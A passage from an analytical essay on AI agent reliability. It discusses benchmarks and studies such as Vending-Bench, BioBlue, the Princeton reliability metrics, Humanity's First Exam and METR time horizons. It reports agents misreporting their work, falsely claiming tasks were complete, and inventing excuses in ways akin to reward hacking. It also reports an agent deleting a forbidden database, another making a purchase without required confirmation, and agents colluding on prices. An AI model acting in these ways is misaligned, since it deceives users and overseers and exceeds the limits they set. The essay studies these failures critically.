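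An agent can also repeat an action while wording it differently every time. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, memory files and control of their own virtual machines. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have replaced. Many of the tests were deliberate attacks, but one failure occurred during setup. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered, because the instruction didn't define when a message was finished with. The team first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

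In another case, an agent called Flux mistook its own posts in a chat channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began publishing its source code to compare with the copy's. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. The testers had asked another agent to compare notes with Flux, hoping to start a loop, but nobody had lied to Flux. In both cases the agent lacked a simple record that ordinary software can keep, of which emails it had answered or which posts were its own.

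### Derailment

Some breakdowns start with a small mistake from which the agent never recovers. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, studied these in *Vending-Bench* (2025) by having models run a simulated vending machine. The agent began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, stock the machine through a second agent, set prices and collect the takings. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens. Each model had five runs, scored by the agent's net worth at the end.

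Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, averaged $2,218. The one person who tried the task spent five hours on it and finished with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and finished with $476. Every model had runs that went wrong, and all of these models are now obsolete.

Most of the breakdowns started when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, although they might come later that day. It then tried to stock the machine and failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet wrote to an imaginary executive team to announce that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When told to carry on, it replied that the business was dead, and later that its existence was "metaphysically impossible".

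Other models failed in different ways. OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing actions in text instead of calling the tools to perform them. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money without delivering, although the goods had arrived, and threatened legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It stopped working on the task for hundreds of messages, then began writing a story about its despair, and while writing it found the date on a delivery email. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

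The misread date explains how these episodes began but not why they escalated. They may be feedback loops, in which an alarmed email in the agent's history makes another more likely. The simulation did little to interrupt this, since an agent that stopped using its tools only received the same reminder to continue its mission. Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the breakdowns happened because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was full. Models often perform worse as it fills up. They gave the agents databases for notes and only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, far less than the models could accept. If longer input caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped while the input was still growing. Sonnet's input reached the limit on day 51 on average, but its sales stopped on day 102. Haiku's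 sales stopped on day 8, long before its input reached the limit on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the input reached the limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents that saw more of their history did worse.

This is good evidence against growing input as the sole cause, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. Once the history exceeded 30,000 tokens, the oldest messages dropped out, and an agent that had not written down an order could lose track of it. Forgetting might explain a breakdown on day 102, but not one on day 8.

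In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Claude also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and once claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. In a later phase, with newer models and better tools and procedures, the shop mostly stopped losing money, though people could still talk the models into bad deals. Because the model and the software around it both changed, the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

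By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made all the business decisions, and people restocked the machines for a fee. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the simulation, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries.

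Newer models can keep the simulated business going. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the year with an average balance of $11,182 in a competition between three agents. The agents also misbehaved more capably. They coordinated prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The $11,182 isn't comparable with Sonnet's $2,218 because the rules differ. It is also an average, and in 2025 good averages hid single runs that collapsed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same type, points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Still, an agent that reliably gave up in its first weeks could not have reached $11,182, so the breakdowns of early 2025 were not a fixed property of language models.

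### Drift towards a single quantity

The vending agents failed in many different ways, but the failures that Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) describe in *BioBlue* follow a pattern. They tested two small, now obsolete models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on four very simple 100-step simulations, running each simulation ten times per model.

In one of them, the model had to keep two independent levels close to a target of 100. At each step it chose how much to add to each level, and then random changes raised or lowered them. It couldn't subtract, so the right move when a level was too high was to add nothing. The model saw its full history and a separate score for each part of the task. Both models did well with one level. With two, they often did well for a while and then let one level get far off target.

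In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near the target for about 40 steps, then continued adding to the second until it was more than 220 units too high. At step 97, it earned 4 points for adding 4 units and lost 2,290 for the excess. In another run, nearly every addition to the second level was five units larger than the last, reaching 325 units in one step and leaving the level almost 11,000 above the target. In a different simulation, which rewarded a balance between two growing totals, Haiku began sensibly, but by step 11 it was giving everything to one of them and continued to the end. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance improved the results but didn't prevent such failures.

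Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these models to "runaway optimisers", the hypothetical machines in AI safety arguments that pursue one quantity at the expense of everything else. They argue that the models did more than lose context or become incoherent, since the context window was far from full, the models had handled the task correctly at first, and the failures took the same few forms in different runs.

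The evidence shows that the failures were not random, but it is much weaker on whether the models were maximising anything. In the run that ended more than 220 units too high, GPT-4o mini added successive amounts of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 from step 91 onwards. Maximisation would not explain this countdown, but a text predictor that continues number patterns might well produce it. The same explanation fits the run that climbed in steps of five. It also fits a run of the renewable-resource simulation in which GPT-4o mini repeated the amounts 2, 3, 4 for more than 60 steps and harvested less than it could have.

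Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this kind of self-imitation first among the possible causes. They also suggest that models fall back on maximising when uncertain, that training may teach them to add up goals they should balance, and that long repetition may disturb their internal state. They describe their results as evidence about behaviour, not mechanism. Researchers could test the self-imitation explanation by hiding the model's past actions and showing it only the current levels, which are enough for playing well. If the drift stopped, trimming the agent's history would be a simple remedy. If it continued, developers would probably have to change how they train models to handle competing goals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates, so their experiments can't show how common the drift is, even in these two models.

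### False reports of finished work

Agents also sometimes stop early and report success. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told *Fortune* about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). It claimed to have finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand and doesn't identify the model version, but it matches the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues.

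Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, gives the most detailed account from daily use. He worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, and found that they often oversold their work on large tasks that were hard to check. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

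In pure confabulation, an agent has no information about what it did and makes up something plausible. This may happen when early parts of a long session have dropped out of its input. But an agent that gives the right answer as soon as someone asks had the information all along, so it wasn't purely confabulating. Greenblatt repeatedly saw agents disclose problems only when asked. For instance, an agent that had set up some new computers said nothing about the errors its script had produced until he asked why the machines didn't work.

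The test isn't perfect, because a question like "did you complete everything?" hints that something is missing. Greenblatt noticed that his models sometimes took a request to look for issues as a sign that there was one. To rule this out, someone would have to ask the same question about finished work and see how often the agent wrongly said it was incomplete.

Greenblatt's explanation is close to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. If graders can't easily tell whether a hard task is complete, training will reward work that looks complete. He thinks this has taught models a loose set of habits, such as skipping the parts where a failure would show, and he doubts that they deliberately plan to deceive. The omissions fit this explanation, since the skipped parts were usually harder and not easy to test automatically. But he infers the cause from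 behaviour, without access to the models' training.

Pressure to save money may also play a part. Nolan quotes Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, as saying that human graders favoured long answers, which were expensive. Singhal says developers who then push too hard for brevity get models that quietly do less than users asked. A similar case came up in the spring of 2026, when Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD examined nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

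Models may make some false reports because they can't judge their own work. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay asked how to tell such a model from one that misrepresents its work. Greenblatt concedes that in many of his examples he isn't sure which kind he is seeing.

Each of these causes calls for a different remedy. An agent that loses track of its actions needs a record of them. A company can correct a faulty setting without training a new model. If a model can't judge its own work, developers can give it smaller tasks or replace it with a more capable one. If training has rewarded the appearance of success, reminders will do little, and developers have to change what they reward.

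Greenblatt's attempts to solve the problem suggest that this last cause was at work in his case. He told Opus 4.5 to be thorough, but it still often stopped early. When he added a checklist, it made up time limits as an excuse for not finishing. He then had the software block it from stopping until it declared every item done, and it sometimes did so falsely. Splitting the work into smaller tasks and having a separate agent look for gaps helped, but this made everything slower, and the reviewing agents sometimes accepted the misleading write-ups. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too much time on it.

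A full context window seems to matter more here than it did for the vending machines. Opus 4.5 tended to wrap up its work just before the window filled. Opus 4.6, with a window five times as large, left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, and Redwood Research's essay attributes most of that improvement to the larger window. The essay reflects mainly one person's experience, and Greenblatt says he pushes agents to the edge of what they can do, where such problems are more common.

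A false report does less harm when its claim is easy to check. A program can quickly compare "I read all 80 files" with the log, whatever caused the falsehood, but no log is enough to establish whether a research project was done well. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, even on tasks as demanding for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. If he is right, premise 1 will hold longest for the tasks where premise 3 is strongest.

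## Consistency: why a capable system can still be unreliable

In the simulated vending business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than any other model, yet in its worst run it sold nothing. The model and the instructions were the same in every run. An average doesn't show whether a system always fails at the same tasks or at different ones each time. This difference can matter more than the average to someone deciding what work to give the system.

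### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90 and never solves the other 10. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving any task each time it tries. An ordinary test would give both a score of about 90%.

Repeating the tasks shows the difference between A and B. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For A, both are 90% however often it tries. For B, pass@5 is 99.999% (1 − 0.1⁵), but pass^5 is only 59% (0.9⁵).

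People can divide the work with A. Once they know which ten tasks it can't do, they can do those themselves and leave the other 90 to A unchecked. The ten need to have something recognisable in common, such as all involving handwritten invoices, because next month's tasks won't be identical to this month's. With B, about ten of the 100 results will be wrong, but a different ten each time, so its users have to check all 100 to find them. Premise 3, that finding the errors takes about as much effort as doing the work, is therefore a much stronger objection to B than to A.

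B has an advantage when a quick test shows whether a result is right, as a program's test suite sometimes does, because its users can rerun the failures. About one task in ten fails the first time and one in a hundred fails twice, so almost everything gets done within a few attempts, while A keeps failing the same ten. An inconsistent agent can therefore be more useful than a consistent one with the same average success rate if checking is easy and mistakes are harmless. Inconsistency does the most harm when checking takes a lot of work or a failed attempt can't be undone.

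### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) draws the same distinction between fixed and unpredictable failures, and argues that a success rate leaves out much of what users need to know. In one of its examples, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in July 2025 although its instructions explicitly forbade such changes. In another, a newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a grocery order without getting the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguards required. Ten journalists asked New York City's chatbot for businesses the same question and received different, incorrect answers.

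Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers define reliability in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and industrial process control. They found four concerns common to these fields and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
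| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Faulty tools, altered surroundings, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining the two |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Compliance with rules, severity of harm |

Only one of the four consistency metrics concerns whether the agent succeeds, and the others concern how it gets there. Suppose an agent handles one order by checking the stock, charging the customer's card and shipping the goods, but on the next order charges the card before it checks the stock. The agent gets full marks for using the same mix of actions, but only a third for their sequence, because two of the three steps have changed places. Both customers may get their goods, but if something interrupts the second order after the charge and before the stock check,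 the customer has paid for an item that may be out of stock.

For much other work, how an agent reaches the result hardly matters. Two good programmers will fix the same bug in different ways, and that doesn't make either of them unreliable. An overall reliability score that includes consistency in the order of actions will therefore understate how dependable an agent is for a user who cares only about the result.

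Robustness is simpler to measure. If an agent solves 80% of tasks as originally worded and 72% after someone rewords them without changing the meaning, its score for robustness to wording is 72/80, or 0.9. The same ratio measures robustness to faulty tools and to harmless changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a database that returns its columns in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues cover only accidents and natural variation, not deliberate attacks.

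The predictability metrics bear most directly on how much effort checking takes. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping tasks according to the agent's stated confidence, taking the average gap between confidence and actual success, and subtracting it from 1. They measure discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

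An agent can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. If B reports 90% confidence on every task, its calibration is perfect, but its users cannot tell which ten results are wrong. If it instead reports 95% on the tasks it gets right and 60% on those it gets wrong, it is too confident about its failures, and its calibration falls to about 0.9. Its discrimination is perfect, however, so users need to check only the ten low-confidence results. Good discrimination would make B nearly as easy to work with as A, without making it succeed more often.

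Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which poses questions for general-purpose assistants, and 26 from tau-bench, which simulates customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both tests, but reliability improved only modestly. The relationship between accuracy and reliability also differed between the two tests, so nobody can infer an agent's reliability from its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency and predictability need the most urgent research.

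Their preprint is dated February 2026, so it can't cover models released since. It shows that reliability was rising slowly over the period, which is too weak a finding to establish premise 1.

### What the consistency score counts

Some of the lag may come from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency of outcomes. For each task they take the share of attempts that succeeded, *p*, and the sample variance of the results, *s*², with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0. The task's score is

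1 − *s*² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

plus a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

The division is meant to separate consistency from accuracy, but when every result is either 1 or 0, it removes almost all the information. With five attempts, *s*² is 1.25 times *p*(1 − *p*) unless all five attempts agree, so the task scores 1 − 1.25, or −0.25. An agent that succeeds in four attempts (*s*² = 0.20, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16) therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds in three (*s*² = 0.30, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.24). If all five attempts agree, *s*² is zero and the task scores 1.

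Rabanser and colleagues state that all their scores lie between 0 and 1, so they presumably count negative values as zero. The metric would then be the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same result. Agent A would score 100% and agent B about 59%, so the metric does distinguish them, but it has some odd properties.

A task that an agent solves four times out of five counts the same as one it solves only once, and an agent that fails at everything gets a perfect score. The score also depends on the number of attempts. With ten attempts instead of five, B's score would drop from 59% to 35% without any change in its behaviour, so scores from tests with different numbers of attempts aren't comparable.

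A model's consistency can also fall as the model improves. Suppose an old model always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40. Its accuracy is 60%, and its consistency, the share of tasks on which it gets the same result every time, is 100%. A new model still always solves the 60, and solves 20 of the other 40 three times out of five. Its accuracy rises to 72% but its consistency falls to 80%, although it does at least as well as the old model on every task.

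The fall matters because people who knew they had to do those 20 tasks themselves can no longer be sure. But it doesn't show that the new model became more erratic at work it could already do. This metric depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it, because an agent that always fails a task will usually start to succeed sometimes before it succeeds every time. This objection applies to only one of the twelve metrics, so it can't explain the whole lag.

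### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a related question about the failures themselves: how much of a model's error is a consistent mistake, and how much is variation from one run to the next? The group includes researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They use an old result in statistics, which splits error into two parts:

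error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its results around that average. Statisticians usually measure variance across separately trained models, but Hägele and colleagues measure it by giving one model the same task many times. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

For the two imaginary agents, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the right result is always 1. B's average on any task is 0.9, so its bias is 0.1 and its squared bias is 0.01. The variance of its results is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. B's total error is 0.10, and variance makes up 90% of it, so B's error-incoherence is 90%. On each of the ten tasks A can't do, its average is 0, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. A's error-incoherence is therefore zero, although its overall error is the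 same as B's.

When results are pass or fail, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed attempt would have succeeded if the agent had tried again. High error-incoherence is therefore fairly good for someone who can tell which attempts failed, because they can retry those, but bad for someone who can't tell.

Hägele and colleagues used this pass-or-fail form for SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, by checking which unit tests each attempt passed. For multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, they asked the models to give each option a probability and used a version of the formula for probabilities. They also asked questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have replaced. In most experiments,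 each model answered every question at least 30 times.

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took longer reasoning or more actions. These questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

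This doesn't establish that long reasoning makes models erratic. A model that is unsure may both reason for longer and arrive at different answers, in which case the length is a symptom of its uncertainty. Another of their results supports this explanation. When they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly, but it should have risen if length were the cause. For agents, such a symptom can serve as a warning. If an agent takes far more steps than usual on a familiar task, that may be a good reason to check the result.

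Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. Within the Qwen3 family, which runs up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but less consistent or about the same on the hardest ones, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum, and variance made up a growing share of the error as the networks got larger.

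Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence. This does not necessarily support premise 1, because error-incoherence is the fraction of error that is random, and that fraction can rise while the amount of random error falls. Suppose a model fails at 40 tasks in 100 and half of its error is random, while its successor fails at 10 and 80% of its error is random. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, but the random part of the error has fallen from 20 to 8 failures per 100 tasks. Hägele and colleagues note that a model can have a lower error rate and higher error-incoherence, and Qwen3's error did fall with size.

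Random error is also easier to reduce than bias. Averaging nine of B's attempts cuts the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and leaves the squared bias at 0.01, so the total error falls by four fifths. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts, known as ensembling, reduced error-incoherence. A system can let several attempts vote on an answer, but voting can't restore a database that one attempt has already deleted.

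The title of their study comes from their broader expectation that very capable AI will cause something like industrial accidents, through unpredictable misbehaviour, more often than it will consistently pursue a goal nobody intended. That claim goes well beyond what they measured. An agent can have one constant goal and still produce inconsistent results. If a coding agent always tries to make its work look finished but finds a different shortcut each time, its unit test results will vary. Ryan Greenblatt's experience with agents that oversold their work fits that description fairly well.

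Hägele and colleagues accept that bias is meaningful only relative to a chosen target, and they used tasks with a clear target where they could. They don't treat consistent errors as harmless, and they conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important, because those errors would remain even if a model were perfectly coherent. They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but this is weak evidence about machines because the survey measured people's impressions.

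### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most of those results come from difficult tasks, where nobody expects a model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a new test from Google DeepMind, uses questions that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts, 58% of which include an image. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

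The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four variants correctly on each of four attempts, which is 16 right answers out of 16. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They passed every family of prompts when one success in four was enough, but an average of 85.8% when they had to be right every time, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Astra's 92.4% is a share of families, so the share of single questions it always gets right must be at least as high.

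The gap between best case and worst case is far larger for some other models. Kelly and colleagues show 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All 12 scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed every time. Somebody choosing a model to work unattended would learn almost nothing from the first set of scores.

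If a model got each answer right 98% of the time and its errors fell at random, like B's, it would give 16 right answers in a row only 72% of the time. All five top models did better than 80%, although none was more than about 98% accurate on single attempts, so their errors must be bunched. They pass most families every time and have trouble with a minority, which makes them more like A than their single-attempt scores alone would suggest. Unlike A, which never solves its ten tasks, these models sometimes succeed even in their worst families.

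Knowing that errors cluster is more useful when the errors are similar, and most of these were mistakes in visual perception, which made up 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A firm could reasonably let such a model sort written complaints but have a person count the pallets in a photograph.

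These figures don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed. Each family grew from a seed prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. A random sample of equally easy questions would surely give higher scores. The selection also makes progress harder to judge, because it counts against the five models used to pick the questions but not against later ones.

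With that caveat, progress seems to have been fast. Kelly and colleagues wrote the seeds in May and June 2026, using models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for the selection. By November, the best model was passing more than 90% of families. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* calls the progress over those six months significant, and the company is already asking the public for new questions that models still get wrong.

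Agents do much worse on longer everyday jobs. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, which tests agents on multi-step personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and occasional phishing attempts. Each agent tried every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

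ShellBench also shows why counting successes isn't enough. About 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. The agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts at one task, and in 79.5% of attempts at another they overlooked a child who needed picking up from school. Nobody should trust these agents with a family calendar, but the school pick-up error is close to consistent, so a parent could predict it and a simple rule might prevent it.

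The software around the model also affected the success rate. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded in 56% of attempts in one software environment and 38.1% in another. Changing an agent's environment can therefore matter as much for users as changing its model.

### Whether inconsistency persists as ability grows

Pass^k must lag behind accuracy over part of the range. The table gives the figures for an agent like B, whose errors occur at random.

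| Success rate per attempt | All five attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 97% | 86% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

When the success rate goes from 50% to 80%, an impressive improvement on most tests, pass^5 only reaches 33%. It then rises quickly as the success rate goes from 90% to 99%. We would therefore expect a period in which models get much better but remain hard to rely on, whether they were on their way to being dependable or were going to get stuck at 97%, so we can't tell from the lag alone which will happen.

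It is clearer that models are becoming more reliable. Reliability rose modestly in the Princeton tests. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, even where those errors became less consistent. The best models now pass most of the questions that Kelly and colleagues selected half a year earlier because they were hard for models. This evidence supports a weaker version of premise 1, in which unreliability falls more slowly than average scores rise, but not a version in which it stays the same as ability grows.

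Tests of this size can't show how low the failure rate will go. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets such a standard takes about 300,000 attempts without a single failure. The Princeton tests gave each model 955 attempts, so even a perfect record would only have shown that a model failed less than about once in 320. Most office work doesn't need to be nearly that reliable, but for work that does, these tests could not reliably distinguish an agent that met the standard from one that failed once in 1,000 attempts, a hundred times too often. The second agent would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of a perfect record.

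Users may also notice less improvement than test scores show, because they don't keep giving agents the same tasks. People keep doing the work that a model always fails at and stop noticing the work it always gets right, so the erratic results they see come from the tasks in between. As models improve, users give them harder work and keep running into inconsistency, even while last year's tasks become routine. Qwen3's results are consistent with this explanation, since the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest.

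Premise 1 is therefore most plausible when a general AI is working near the limit of its ability. If ordinary professional work lay well inside that limit, the premise could be true and barely weaken the opposing case. The coffee mugs are the main reason for caution, because models and people find different tasks hard. People who delegate work to a model can't assume that a task is safe just because they find it easy.

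## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent that rarely fails at any one step may still fail at most long tasks, because it has many chances to go wrong. The simplest version of premise 2 treats a task as a chain of *n* steps, each of which the agent gets right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, it completes the chain with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

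This is LeCun's formula, with steps in place of tokens. He used it to argue against language models, but it also shows that small improvements in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time. It has an even chance of finishing 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement from 98% to 99% would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps the agent has an even chance of finishing.

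The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from an error, which is its least believable assumption when applied to tokens. An agent that never recovered could make at most about one error per 144,000 tokens to have an even chance of completing a 100,000-token session. Models write wrong or clumsy things far more often than that, and reasoning models often write "Wait" and correct themselves. Most bad tokens must therefore do no harm, or the model must repair the damage later.

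An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 90%.

The formula also treats a task with one error as a failure. That is right for a mathematical proof, where one false step can ruin the result. But an agent that enters 1,000 invoices with 99% accuracy still gets about 990 of them right. Evans, who wanted a table with no errors, would call that a failure, but it might be good enough for someone who needs a rough total for the year.

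### Success rates and task length

Researchers can also measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, then has an agent attempt the same ones. METR then fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

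METR defines a long task as one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. It doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. A software project would therefore count as a long task, but the invoices would not.

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put it at around 110 minutes for the best models then available, such as OpenAI's o3, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

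In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that a simple rule fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The rule assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate is then *p*ⁿ again, with minutes as the steps, and its 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

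The rule fixes every other horizon. With a failure rate *h* per minute, the chance of success on a task of *t* minutes is e^(−*ht*). The task length at which the agent succeeds with probability *q* is therefore ln(1/*q*)/*h*, and dividing one such length by another removes *h*:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

99% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0145

An agent with a 50% horizon of 70 hours would thus be 99% reliable only on tasks of about one hour. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the measurements were.

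People didn't fit the rule as well. In METR's data their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so at a constant failure rate it should have been about 6% on tasks of 12 hours, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he also pointed out that the group mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

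### A failure rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) tested the rule by letting the failure rate change with task length. In his reanalysis of METR's data he used a standard curve from the study of survival times, the Weibull distribution. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the curve gives a success rate of

0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

on a task of length *t*. When *k* is 1, this is Ord's constant rate. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer, and when it is above 1, the failure rate rises.

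Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong and estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most agents. The table shows how much this changes the curve's success rates.

| Task length | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
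|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The lower half of the table weakens premise 2. With a constant failure rate, the agent almost never completes a task eight times as long as its horizon, but with a *k* of 0.6 it completes about one in eleven. If a quick test can show which attempt worked, repeated attempts may be worth paying for.

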